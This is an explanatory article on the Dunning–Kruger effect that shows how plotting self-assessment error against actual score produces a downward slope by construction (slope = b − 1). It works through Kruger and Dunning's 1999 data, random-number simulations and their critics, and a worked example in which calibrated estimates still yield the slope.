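# Plotting self-assessment error against actual performance: what the plot detects and how it misleads

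## What does the plot show, and what is it meant to detect?

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who do badly at a task overestimate their performance more than people who do well at it. It is named after two psychologists, Kruger and Dunning (1999), who reported it in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* after four studies of Cornell University undergraduates. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, lists medical residents, gun owners, tournament chess players and beginning aviators among the groups in which researchers have since found it.

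Researchers usually give people a test, ask them to estimate their scores, and subtract each person's actual score from the estimate. They then plot the difference against the actual score. A downward slope means that the difference falls as scores rise. Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about how much of that slope reflects how well people judge their own performance and how much follows from the arithmetic of the graph.

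### Building the plot

Each person has a score, x, which is their measured performance on the test, and an estimate, y, which is their own judgement of that performance in the same units. The difference is y − x, so zero means a perfect estimate, a positive number means overestimation and a negative number means underestimation. Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues (2017), in *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, describe this order of subtraction as an informal convention of the field.

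They also require that the two numbers measure the same thing. In their study of science literacy, 1,154 people rated their ability to meet 25 specific challenges and took a 25-question test on the same challenges, so both numbers were percentages of the same list. If someone rates herself "8 out of 10 at science" and then gets 60% on a physics quiz, the difference 80 − 60 has no clear meaning.

A difference plot puts y − x on the vertical axis and x on the horizontal axis. Take five people with scores from 20 to 100 (the last column comes in below):

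| Person | Score (x) | Estimate (y) | Difference (y − x) | Regression residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | +30 | +2.0 |
| B | 40 | 55 | +15 | −1.5 |
| C | 60 | 65 | +5 | 0.0 |
| D | 80 | 70 | −10 | −3.5 |
| E | 100 | 85 | −15 | +3.0 |

The height of a point is that person's error, and the average height is the group's error, here +5. The slope is how much the difference changes for each extra point of score. A least-squares line through these five points has a slope of −0.575, so a person who scores 10 points higher has, on average, a difference 5.75 points lower. The line crosses zero at a score of about 69.

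Scatter is the vertical spread of the points around the line, and it reflects how much people with similar scores differ in how well they think they did. The example has hardly any, but real data have plenty. Among Nuhfer and colleagues' participants, the average difference was only 1.2 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the differences was 18.4.

The plot's height, slope and scatter can vary separately, and only the slope is relevant to whether the error depends on the score. If everyone overestimated by exactly 20 points, the plot would be a flat line at +20, reflecting general optimism unrelated to skill. If people's guesses were far off but too high as often as too low at every score, the points would form a thick flat band around zero.

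The difference between estimate and score can fall even as confidence rises. Person A overestimates the most but gives the lowest estimate of the five. The popular version of the effect, in which the least able people are the most confident, would require estimates to fall as scores increase, but in the example they rise from 50 to 85.

### Distance from which line?

On an ordinary scatter plot of estimates against scores, each difference is a point's vertical distance from the identity line y = x, where the estimate equals the score. People used to regression will read the differences as residuals, but a regression residual is the vertical distance from the line that best fits the data. For the five people, that line is y = 39.5 + 0.425x. It predicts an estimate of 48 for person A, who scored 20 and said 50, so A's regression residual is +2, while A's difference is +30.

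The distinction matters because a plot of regression residuals against x never has a linear trend. Least squares chooses its line so that the residuals sum to zero and have no correlation with x. In the table, multiplying each regression residual by the score's difference from the average of 60 gives −80, +30, 0, −70 and +120, which add up to zero.

The identity line is not fitted to the data, so distances from it can trend upward or downward as scores rise. They do so whenever the fitted line is not parallel to the identity line. Here the fitted line has a slope of 0.425, so the differences have a slope of 0.425 − 1 = −0.575. This trend shows only that estimates do not rise point for point with scores, whereas a curve in a residual plot indicates that the model has missed something.

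### What Kruger and Dunning measured

The 1999 paper covers humour, logic and grammar. In Study 1, 65 students rated 30 jokes for funniness. Each student's score was the correlation between their ratings and those of a panel of professional comedians. Eight comedians replied, but the researchers dropped one whose ratings did not agree with the others'. The students then placed their "ability to recognize what's funny" on a percentile scale, where 50 meant exactly average.

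Study 2 used 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test, and Study 3 used 20 grammar questions from a guide to a teachers' examination. Study 4 used ten versions of the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards one must turn over to test a rule. After the test, each student in these three studies estimated the percentile of their general ability, the percentile of their test result, and the number of questions they had answered correctly.

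Kruger and Dunning then ranked the students by score, cut the ranking into four groups, and compared average scores with average estimates. The results for the bottom group were:

| Study | Students (bottom quartile) | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Correct answers: actual | Correct answers: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Humour | 65 (16) | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| 2. Logic | 45 (11) | 12 | 62 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
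| 3. Grammar | 84 (17) | 10 | 61 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| 4. Card puzzles | 140 (37) | 13 | 53 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

The estimated percentiles are for the test result, except in Study 1, where students judged only their ability. Top-quartile students underestimated their percentiles. In Study 2, for instance, they scored at the 86th percentile on the test but placed themselves at the 68th.

The paper uses a quartile chart, now the standard picture of the effect, rather than a difference plot. The chart has the four groups along the horizontal axis, with one line for their average scores and another for their average estimates. Within any group, the average estimate minus the average score equals the average of the individual differences, so the vertical gap between the lines is the group's height in a difference plot. Plotting the four gaps against the four average scores therefore gives a difference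 plot with four points, but without the scatter inside each group.

The study *Dunning-Kruger Effect* gives the averages for all four groups on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a seven-question test whose questions invite a quick wrong answer:

| Quartile | People | Average score | Average estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 70 | 0.56 | 4.81 | +4.25 |
| Second | 50 | 2.00 | 4.94 | +2.94 |
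| Third | 37 | 3.00 | 4.68 | +1.68 |
| Top | 12 | 4.25 | 5.25 | +1.00 |

The gap falls by 3.25 questions from the bottom group to the top because the score line rises by 3.69 questions toward a nearly flat estimate line, which rises by only 0.44.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, drew both plots from one set of data without grouping it. They tested 151 students and graduates on visual reasoning puzzles, and measured skill on a separate batch of puzzles. One pair of graphs shows a fitted line for performance and another for estimates, and the gap between the lines is the error. The other pair plots the error directly, and it slopes down.

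### The pattern and its proposed cause

The name "Dunning–Kruger effect" is used for two claims, and the plot bears on them very differently. The first is that a particular pattern exists, but papers define that pattern differently. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, define the effect as the common finding that poor performers overestimate themselves more than good performers do, which is a claim about the plot's slope. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, define it as a tendency of people with low ability to overestimate their ability, which is strictly a claim about the plot's height at its left end. A group in which everyone overestimated by 20 points would fit only the second definition. Kruger and Dunning's own first prediction was comparative (the incompetent will overestimate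 "compared with their more competent peers"), so slope is the better reading of what they set out to find.

The other claim is Kruger and Dunning's proposed explanation, that in many fields the skill needed to do a task is the same skill needed to judge whether one has done it well. On this account, someone who cannot write grammatical sentences also cannot spot the ungrammatical ones in their own work. Later writers call this the dual-burden account, because unskilled people both perform poorly and are unable to notice it. The proposed cause is a lack of metacognition, the general term for knowledge of one's own thinking.

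A difference plot cannot establish that cause, and Kruger and Dunning used other evidence for it. Some weeks after the grammar test, they asked the bottom and top quartiles back to grade five other students' papers. The grades given by the bottom quartile had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the top quartile.

In Study 4, a randomly chosen half of the students received a short lesson on solving the card puzzles, and then everyone reviewed their own answers. Bottom-quartile students who had the lesson lowered their estimate of their correct answers from 5.3 to 1.0, while those without it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. This is good evidence that people recognise their mistakes once they know how to solve the problem, but weaker evidence that not knowing how produced the slope, since the lesson would correct a bad estimate whatever had caused it.

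Researchers can accept the pattern and reject the proposed cause. McIntosh and colleagues found the negative relation between skill and error that they were looking for, but concluded from confidence ratings on each puzzle that differences in metacognition did not produce it. Dunning, on the other side of the argument, writes that the misjudgements remain whatever produces them, and that "the quarrel is merely over what produces it."

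### Own score or rank among others

People can judge their own score well but misjudge how it compares with everyone else's, or the reverse. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, use "overestimation" for thinking your score is higher than it is and "overplacement" for thinking you rank higher than you do. A student who thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. If she believes hers was the best score in the class when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. The two errors often run in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did better than others.

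The 1999 data show the same split between percentile estimates and score estimates. In Study 2, students on average placed their test result at the 61st percentile, well above the true average of 50, but their estimates of how many questions they got right were about correct (13.3 against 12.9). The top quartile on the grammar test underestimated its percentile by 19 points but overestimated its score by only half a question. Kruger and Dunning concluded that top students know roughly how they did but misjudge other people, assuming that everyone else did well too.

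Because percentiles rank people within a group, the bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th or 13th percentile, however well or badly its members performed. Bottom-quartile students in Study 2 got nearly half the questions right, and those in Study 4 got almost none, yet their average percentiles were 12 and 13. So the bottom group's gap on a percentile chart is about equal to its average estimate minus 12.5.

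### Calibration, reliability and regression toward the mean

Judging the slope requires three more terms. Estimates are calibrated if people who give the same estimate are right on average. If the people who estimate 70 have an average score of 70, their estimate is calibrated, even if some scored 55 and others 85. (Kruger and Dunning use "miscalibrated" more loosely, for any gap between estimate and score.) Calibration groups people by estimate, whereas the difference plot groups them by score, so the same people can look unbiased by one method and biased by the other. Moore and Healy observe that a person with imperfect information may give the best unbiased estimate available to her and still look biased to a researcher who knows her true score.

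Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from error, such as lucky guesses or a badly worded question. The science literacy test that Nuhfer and colleagues used has a reliability of 0.84, so error accounts for 16% of the variation in its scores.

Regression toward the mean occurs whenever two measures are imperfectly related. People who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other, measured in standard deviations. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, illustrate it with height and weight. The 25 shortest people in a group of 100 will not all be among the 25 lightest, so on average they rank higher for weight than for height, and the imperfect correlation is enough to explain this. If the relation is linear with correlation r, people who are z standard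 deviations from the average on one measure will be, on average, r × z standard deviations from the average on the other. Self-ratings and scores in the humour study had a correlation of 0.39, so students two standard deviations below average at judging jokes would, on average, rate themselves only 0.78 standard deviations below the average self-rating.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection. They wrote that the regression effect "virtually guarantees" that the lowest scorers will have perceptions less extreme than their results, but replied that the size of the error still needed explaining. If regression were the only cause, they argued, the top quartile should have underestimated itself about as much as the bottom quartile overestimated itself, but it underestimated itself by far less. McIntosh and Della Sala point out that this symmetry holds only if the average estimate equals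 the average score. In the humour study, the average score was at the 50th percentile and the average estimate was at the 66th.

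## Why does the plot slope downward even for random data?

Suppose the five people with scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 drew their estimates at random from a hat of slips averaging 65, so that no estimate depended on a score. Over many draws, person A, who scored 20, would average an estimate of 65 and a difference of +45. Person E, who scored 100, would average the same estimate but a difference of −35. The average difference falls by 80 points as the score rises by 80, so the slope is −1. Slips with a different average would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope, because each extra point of score would still lower the average difference by one point.

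A difference plot of pure noise therefore looks like strong evidence that the worst performers overestimate themselves and the best underestimate themselves. This happens because the score appears on both axes, once by itself and once subtracted in the difference. The resulting correlation is the shared-variable effect, which medical statisticians call mathematical coupling. In *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) define mathematical coupling as one variable being part of another. Their example is blood pressure trials in which the patients with the highest initial pressure seemed to improve the most. This pattern, which led researchers to conclude that the drugs were more potent in those patients, disappeared under more suitable analyses.

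### The slope is b − 1

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. For each person, subtract the average score from the score and the average estimate from the estimate, then multiply the two results. The covariance, cov(x, y), is the average of these products. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, var(x). On an ordinary scatter plot of estimates against scores, the least-squares line has the slope

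b = cov(x, y) ÷ var(x).

For the difference plot, put y − x in place of y. Covariances subtract term by term, so

cov(y − x, x) = cov(x, y) − cov(x, x) = cov(x, y) − var(x).

Dividing by var(x) gives the slope of the difference plot:

slope = b − 1.

Fontanari and Santos (2025) start from the same ratio in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*. They write for biologists who measure animals twice and plot the change against the first measurement, for instance to learn whether the least heat-tolerant lizards gain the most from acclimation. The first measurement corresponds to the score here, and the second to the estimate.

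In the five-person example, the average score is 60, the average estimate is 65 and the average difference is +5. The table shows the subtraction for each person, where the last column equals the "score × estimate" column minus the "score squared" column.

| Person | Score, from average | Estimate, from average | Score × estimate | Score squared | Score × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −15 | 600 | 1,600 | −1,000 |
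| B | −20 | −10 | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | +20 | +5 | 100 | 400 | −300 |
| E | +40 | +20 | 800 | 1,600 | −800 |
| Average | | | 340 | 800 | −460 |

So b is 340 ÷ 800 = 0.425, and the slope of the difference plot is −460 ÷ 800 = −0.575. The formula is exact for any set of numbers, regardless of how many there are, how they are distributed or where they came from.

The plot's slope is b − 1, where b is the slope of estimates against scores. If estimates are unrelated to scores, b is 0 and the plot has a slope of −1. If estimates rise point for point with scores, b is 1 and the plot is flat. Most real data fall in between. In Kruger and Dunning's logic study, the top quartile's actual percentile was 74 points above the bottom quartile's, but its estimated percentile was only 6 points higher. A line through those two groups has b = 6 ÷ 74, or about 0.08, so the plot's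 slope is about −0.92, close to the −1 that random estimates would produce.

The slope can also be positive, when estimates exaggerate the real gaps between people and b exceeds 1. When b is 1, the two lines of a quartile chart run parallel, so Nuhfer and colleagues go too far when they write in their 2017 paper that sorting pairs by one member "invariably" makes the lines cross.

### How strong the correlation looks

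Researchers often report a correlation instead of a slope. To turn one into the other, divide the covariance by the two standard deviations (SD). The variance of the difference is var(x) + var(y) − 2cov(x, y), so if r is the ordinary correlation between estimates and scores,

corr(y − x, x) = [r × SD(y) − SD(x)] ÷ √[var(x) + var(y) − 2r × SD(x) × SD(y)].

When scores and estimates are equally spread out, this shrinks to

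corr(y − x, x) = −√((1 − r) ÷ 2).

| Correlation of estimate with score (r) | Slope of the difference plot | Correlation in the difference plot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.71 |
| 0.19 | −0.81 | −0.64 |
| 0.39 | −0.61 | −0.55 |
| 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.22 |

In the top row, the slope is −1 but the correlation is only −0.71, because the differences vary with both the scores and the random estimates. If the two vary equally, scores account for half of the variance of the differences, so the size of the correlation is the square root of one half, or about 0.71.

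The plot slopes downward even when people judge themselves well. When self-estimates correlate with actual performance at r = 0.9, they rank people in nearly the right order, but the error still has a correlation of −0.22 with performance. In a sample of a few hundred, that correlation is statistically significant by conventional standards.

The table assumes equal spreads, and the picture changes a good deal without them. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, simulated four groups of stroke patients to show how. The proportional recovery rule holds that most patients regain a fixed share of the movement they have lost, so its supporters, too, plot a difference (later score minus first score) against one of its parts. Two of the simulated groups had follow-up scores as spread out as the first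 scores, and two had follow-up scores with only 0.4 times the spread. The formulas give these values for the four combinations:

| r | SD(y) ÷ SD(x) | b | Slope of the difference plot | Correlation in the difference plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | −0.64 | −0.96 |

The bottom two rows have almost the same correlation in the difference plot, although the two measures are unrelated in one row and closely related in the other. So a correlation of −0.95 between error and score doesn't show whether people have any idea how they did. Determining that also requires r and the two spreads.

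### Poor judgement or cautious numbers?

The spreads matter because b and r measure different things. The correlation r shows how closely the points follow some straight line, whatever its steepness. The slope b is that steepness, and the two are linked by

b = r × SD(y) ÷ SD(x).

Magnus and Peresetsky point out that researchers often confuse the correlation between estimates and scores (r) with the slope of estimates on scores (b). Suppose everyone's estimate is exactly 40 plus half their score, so someone who scored 20 says 50 and someone who scored 100 says 90. The correlation is 1, and the scores can be calculated exactly from the estimates. But the estimates have half the spread of the scores, so b is 0.5 and the difference plot has a slope of −0.5. Conversely, if r is only 0.5 but the estimates are twice as spread out as the scores, b is 1 and the difference plot is flat, even though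 individual estimates are often far off.

Magnus and Peresetsky use "regression to the mean" for any case in which b is between 0 and 1. The more common definition, in standard units, depends only on r. By that definition, the people who say 40 plus half their score show no regression toward the mean, but their plot still slopes downward.

The five-person example is nearly a case of this kind. Its correlation is 0.98, but the estimates have an SD of 12.2 and the scores an SD of 28.3. A perfect correlation with the same spreads would have given b = 0.433 instead of 0.425. Almost the whole slope of −0.575 therefore comes from the estimates varying less than the scores, and hardly any from people misjudging who did better than whom. A teacher can't tell from the slope of the difference plot which of these is happening, but might want to know, because people who merely avoid extreme numbers need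 different advice from people who cannot tell a good performance from a bad one.

### The same picture, sheared

An ordinary scatter plot of estimates against scores becomes a difference plot when every point moves down by its own score. Person A goes down 20 points, from 50 to +30, and person E goes down 100, from 85 to −15. Geometers call this a shear because each point moves vertically in proportion to its horizontal position. The identity line becomes the horizontal line at zero, and a horizontal line becomes a line with a slope of −1.

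Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023) use this in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* to argue that the two plots model the same relationship. Subtracting the scores moves any line fitted to the scatter plot down with the points, so each point stays the same distance above or below the line. For example, Person A's regression residual is +2 on both plots. Adding the scores back restores the original plot exactly, so the difference plot contains no information that the scatter plot lacks.

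The correlation does change, because the shear alters the total vertical spread but not the residuals. Chong and colleagues show that the correlation is stronger in the difference plot when b is below 0.5 and in the scatter plot when b is above 0.5. For the five people, b is 0.425, and the correlations are −0.99 in the difference plot and 0.98 in the scatter plot. Neither is an inflated version of the other. Reporting that scores "explain" 98% of the variation in error adds no finding beyond reporting that they explain 96% of the variation in estimates.

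Chong and colleagues also apply the objection about shared variables in reverse. If x is the score and z is the estimate minus the score, then the estimate is x + z, so it contains the score just as the difference does. If z is unrelated to x and the two are equally spread out, estimates and scores will correlate at +0.71, and nobody would dismiss that as an artefact. Chong and colleagues conclude that coupling is a matter of notation, except where it involves errors in measuring x. The algebra seems right, but it doesn't solve the practical problem that readers expect unrelated data to look flat, even though such data slopes downward on a difference plot.

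### Which hypothesis does the test reject?

Standard software tests whether a slope or correlation differs from zero. On an ordinary scatter plot, zero means that estimates are unrelated to scores. On a difference plot, the slope is b − 1, so the same test checks whether b differs from 1, the value at which estimates rise point for point with scores.

The same data can reject both hypotheses. For the five people, the standard error of the slope is 0.048 on either plot, because the residuals are the same. Testing b against 0 gives t = 0.425 ÷ 0.048, or about 8.9. Testing it against 1 gives t = −0.575 ÷ 0.048, or about −12. Both results are significant at the 1% level even with five people, so these people's estimates clearly rise with their scores and their errors clearly fall.

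If estimates and scores are unrelated and equally spread out, the expected correlation in a difference plot is −0.71, and Goldsmith and colleagues say that this is then the value to test against, rather than zero. A negative correlation that differs significantly from zero is therefore not enough to show that estimates and scores are related. When the spreads are equal, a correlation of −0.5 would be a sign that people know something about their performance, because it is weaker than chance would produce.

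The other mistake is to assume that "no effect" means "no relation between the two measures". Fontanari and Santos criticise biologists for this. If a treatment changes every animal by the same amount, the first and second measurements are strongly related, with a slope of 1 when there is no measurement error. Likewise, if everyone overestimates by 20 points regardless of skill, b is 1. Some researchers shuffle the second measurements among the participants thousands of times and compare the real correlation with the shuffled ones. This accounts for the shared variable, but it tests for complete independence, so for self-assessment it can show only whether estimates carry any information about scores. Finding out whether errors depend on scores requires testing whether b differs from 1.

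Both corrections imply that the flat line researchers use as their benchmark on a difference plot appears only when estimates rise point for point with actual scores. People who know nothing about their own scores cannot produce this line, and few groups of people do.

### The random-number studies

Ackerman, Beier and Bowen published a simulation of this kind in 2002, three years after Kruger and Dunning's paper, in *What We Really Know About Our Abilities and Our Knowledge*. According to Magnus and Peresetsky, the simulation used two random variables with a correlation of 0.19, representing objective and self-reported knowledge, and produced plots like Kruger and Dunning's quartile chart.

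For bell-shaped data with r = 0.19, the bottom quartile by score averages the 12.5th percentile on the test, but its estimates, ranked among all the estimates, average about the 43rd. The top quartile averages 87.5 on the test and about 57 on the estimates. The gap, estimate minus score, is therefore about +31 points for the bottom quartile and −31 for the top.

The 2002 simulation got less attention than later ones. When the press covered newer random-number studies, a 2021 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, said "this isn't news at all".

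The best known of the newer studies, *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements* (Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues, 2016), introduced the science literacy data from 1,154 undergraduates, graduate students and professors. The participants took the Science Literacy Concept Inventory, which has multiple-choice questions about how science works as a way of knowing and does not depend on remembering facts. Before the test, they rated themselves in a knowledge survey with one item for each test question, where 2 means "I can do this very well", 1 means "partially" and 0 means "not yet".

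The self-assessment survey had a reliability of 0.93, and the test had a reliability of 0.84. The average was 73.6% for test scores and 74.8% for self-ratings, and the correlation between the two was 0.60.

The researchers then replaced people's data with random numbers. *Quantifying Metacognition* (Nuhfer) proposes graphing random data in every format that researchers use, to learn what pure randomness looks like in each. *A Question of Numeracy* (Nuhfer and Wirth), a poster from the same project, gives several of the results. One check compared each person's total on the odd-numbered survey items with their total on the even-numbered ones. The correlation was 0.876 for the real totals and −0.02 for the random ones. Someone who feels confident about half of the challenges tends to feel confident about the other half, so the self-ratings are not noise.

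Nuhfer and Wirth set a difference plot of 1,154 pairs of random numbers beside one published by Pazicni and Bauer, who had asked chemistry students to judge their performance on an exam. Pazicni and Bauer reported that the students' errors were "strongly correlated with exam performance", with a correlation of −0.587. For the random numbers, the correlation was −0.72.

The formula explains the −0.72 without the ceiling effect that Nuhfer and Wirth blame (nobody can go above 100%). It gives −0.71 for two unrelated measures with equal spreads, even on a scale with no limits, and a gap of 0.01 is well within chance for 1,154 pairs. Limits do affect real data, but in other ways. With equal spreads, the chemistry result of −0.587 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.31 between estimates and exam scores, so the students' self-ratings would have been modestly informative.

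Nuhfer and colleagues used such comparisons to sort the common graphs by how easily noise can be mistaken for a finding. The four kinds they judged troublesome were scatter plots of y − x against x, column charts of the same differences averaged by quartile or other ranked group, line charts of group averages such as Kruger and Dunning's, and some histograms. They considered two kinds fairly safe. One is a scatter plot of y against x with a fitted line and a point for each person. The other has a point for each question and plots the average self-rating against the share of people who answered correctly.

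Their preference for the ordinary scatter plot makes sense, even though a shear turns it into the difference plot. On a scatter plot, the real data, at r = 0.60, are easy to distinguish from the shapeless cloud that random pairs form. On a difference plot, both slope downward. If the self-ratings and test scores have equal spreads, the correlation there would be about −0.45 for the real data and −0.71 for random pairs, and a reader would have to know the second value to see that the real data differ from noise.

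The question-by-question plot is less relevant because it shows that people as a group know which questions are hard, and a group could know that perfectly even if its weakest members all overrated themselves. Its correlation of 0.76 is higher than the 0.60 for individuals because averaging over 1,154 people cancels most of their separate errors.

Even a graph that avoids this artifact can be described in more than one way. Nuhfer and colleagues take the correlation of 0.60 as evidence that people generally judge their competence well. But if self-assessments and actual scores are equally spread, the same correlation means that b, the slope of self-assessment against actual score, is 0.6. Participants who scored 20 points below average would then, on average, overestimate themselves by 8 points more than the average participant did.

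## If random data give the same slope, is the effect unreal?

Some writers conclude from the random-number studies that the Dunning–Kruger effect does not exist. Blair Fix makes the bluntest case in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (2022), a post on the blog Economics from the Top Down. Fix's "autocorrelation" is the shared-variable effect under another name. (Statisticians mostly keep the word for a series of measurements that correlates with its own earlier values.)

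### A variable correlated with itself

Fix adds two unrelated variables, x and y, to make a third, z. z correlates strongly with x, but mostly because it contains x, while y adds noise. Someone who didn't know how z was made could mistake the correlation for a discovery. Fix sees the same problem in Kruger and Dunning's quartile chart, where readers compare the gap between the lines (y − x) with the score (x).

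Fix then tells a story about psychologists who test 1,000 people and ask them to assess themselves. A scatter plot of estimates against scores shows no pattern, and people of all abilities seem equally bad at predicting their results. When the psychologists calculate each person's error instead, it falls steeply as scores rise. Their quartile chart shows an even bigger effect than the 1999 original. The data curator then confesses to losing the data and replacing them with random numbers. Fix concludes that the effect "has nothing to do with human psychology".

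A reader commenting under Fix's post pointed out that if estimates are random numbers between 0 and 100, someone who scored 20 has an 80% chance of overestimating their score, and someone who scored 80 has a 20% chance.

The argument also needs the principle that random noise can't reproduce a real psychological effect. Jonathan Jarry proposed this in a 2020 article for McGill University, which Fix credits with the idea. If people had a bias toward calling heads, for example, they would call heads more often than a computer choosing at random. Random numbers do reproduce the Dunning–Kruger pattern, so on this principle the pattern isn't psychological.

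### Gaze's fictional people

Eric Gaze, a mathematician who worked with Nuhfer on the random-number studies, made a similar case for a general audience in Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn’t What You Think It Is*. Gaze and his colleagues gave 1,154 fictional people random test scores and random self-rankings from 1 to 100, then split them into quarters by score. The average self-ranking in every quarter was about 50. The bottom quarter's actual average was 12.5, so people in that quarter overestimated themselves by an average of 37.5 points.

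In Kruger and Dunning's logic study, the bottom quarter overestimated its percentile by 49.5 points. Random numbers would produce a gap of 37.5 points, about three-quarters of that. General optimism could explain nearly all the rest, since the students' average self-ranking was the 61st percentile, 11 points above the midpoint.

Gaze also argues that low scorers don't judge themselves badly. In the same study, the bottom quarter got about 10 of the 20 questions right, the top quarter got about 17, and both groups guessed about 14. Gaze calls this "not terrible" for either group, which is a fair description of the size of the errors. But the two groups guessed about the same score even though their actual scores were about seven questions apart, so their guesses contained almost no information about which group they belonged to.

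His other evidence is the science literacy test. In the bottom quarter, 16.5% of students significantly overestimated their ability and 3.9% significantly underestimated it, leaving nearly 80% who judged themselves fairly well. This is decent evidence against the caricature that incompetent people are hopelessly deluded, but weaker evidence against the slope, because Gaze gives no matching figures for the other quarters, and in this one overestimators outnumber underestimators by about four to one. Dunning objects that Nuhfer's team collected finely graded self-ratings and then sorted people into crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident. With that cut-off, someone who scores 50 but estimates 69 counts as accurate.

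### What would data without the effect look like?

Fix and Jarry both use random numbers to represent people who lack the effect. That works for calling coin flips, where someone who guesses at random is also unbiased. It doesn't work for self-assessment, because people whose estimates are random know nothing about how they did, which is itself a failure of self-knowledge. People who knew their scores would produce a flat difference plot.

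Readers made this reply under Fix's post almost at once. One wrote that data built to exclude the effect would show people knowing exactly how good they are. Another gave the example of researchers who ask adults how tall they are and get random answers. Short people would overestimate their height on average, tall people would underestimate it, and the shared variable would account for the whole slope. The result would still be about psychology, because it would show that adults don't know how tall they are.

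Philosophers discussed the argument in Daily Nous' *Dunning-Kruger Discussion* (2022). Amy Seymour of Fordham University called Fix's claims "vastly overstated". A commenter signed "UK Postdoc" pointed out that if estimates always matched skill, y would equal x and there would be no effect. The mismatch is therefore an empirical discovery, since people could have turned out to judge their own skill accurately.

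Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, simulated 1,000 people with some self-knowledge. Skill levels had an average of 100 and an SD of 15, and the test measured skill perfectly. Each person's estimate was their skill plus a random error with an SD of 5. The estimates rose point for point with skill, so a difference plot would be flat. Greenberg and Cobeta then raised the SD of the errors to 30, twice the SD of skill, and the trend barely changed.

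The second run shows that noise in the estimates does not by itself produce the slope, though both camps tend to blame it on "noise". The estimates in that run have a correlation of only about 0.45 with skill, but at every skill level they are too high as often as too low, so the average estimate still rises as much as skill does.

Fix is right, though, that the chart can't be evidence for Kruger and Dunning's proposal that skilled people have an insight that unskilled people lack. In the imaginary data set, the best performers know as little about their scores as the worst, yet the chart still seems to show deluded incompetents and modest experts.

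Freethought Blogs' *Muddling the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2018) reaches the same conclusion without random numbers. Suppose everyone ranks themselves at the 70th percentile. The bottom quarter then overestimates its rank by an average of 57.5 points, while the quarter just above the median does so by only 7.5. The higher group looks much more self-aware, but only because the guess everyone makes happens to be close to its actual rank.

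Fix is wrong to conclude that this chart has nothing to do with people just because it cannot show a special deficit among the unskilled. As further evidence, his post cites Nuhfer's team, who sorted people by academic rank instead of test score and found average errors near zero from freshmen to professors. A commenter replied that rank is not the skill in question. Similarly, finding that old and young people misjudge their heights equally would not show whether short people overestimate theirs.

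### Calibrated people can produce the slope

Even if random estimates are a failure of self-knowledge, a downward slope is not necessarily a measure of bad judgement, as a worked example shows.

Suppose that skill in a group follows a bell curve with an average of 70 and an SD of 10, and that each person's test score equals their skill. People don't see their scores, but each has a rough sense of how the test went. This signal equals the score plus a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and an SD of 10. Everyone knows both bell curves and reports the best estimate they can of their own score.

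The best estimate is not the signal itself. Take someone whose signal is 50. She may have scored 40 and come away feeling 10 points too good about it, or scored 60 and come away feeling 10 points too bad. Errors of these two sizes are equally likely, but in this group scores of 60 are about 55 times as common as scores of 40. Her signal is therefore much more likely to be too low than too high, and she should estimate something above 50. How far above depends on the two spreads:

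weight on the signal = var(skill) ÷ [var(skill) + var(error)] = 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.5.

So the best estimate is halfway between 70 and the signal, and she should say 60.

Moore and Healy's theory of confidence uses the same reasoning: the best estimate lies between what a person expected beforehand and what the evidence suggests. A student who feels that she got everything right may lower her guess because she suspects that she missed some trick questions. *Is the Dunning-Kruger effect real?* (Cobeta and Greenberg, 2024) gives the example of a beginner at darts. After three misses, she should rate herself slightly below the average beginner, since decent players miss too, but after 100 terrible throws she should conclude that she is bad at darts.

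If we sort the group by score, the errors in the signals cancel out at every score, so people who scored 50 have an average signal of 50 and an average estimate of 60.

| Score | Average signal | Average estimate | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 60 | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| 90 | 90 | 80 | −10 |

The difference falls by 20 points as the score rises by 40, so the plot has a slope of −0.5. The pattern is also clear in individuals, since about 98% of people who scored 50 overestimate (their estimates average 60, with an SD of 5). The correlation between difference and score is −0.71, the same value that unrelated estimates and scores with equal spreads would give.

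The bias disappears when the same people are sorted by estimate instead. Everyone who says 60 had a signal of 50. Their scores vary with an SD of about 7 but average exactly 60, with half of these people overestimating and half underestimating. Those who say 80 average exactly 80, and the estimates are calibrated in the same way at every other level.

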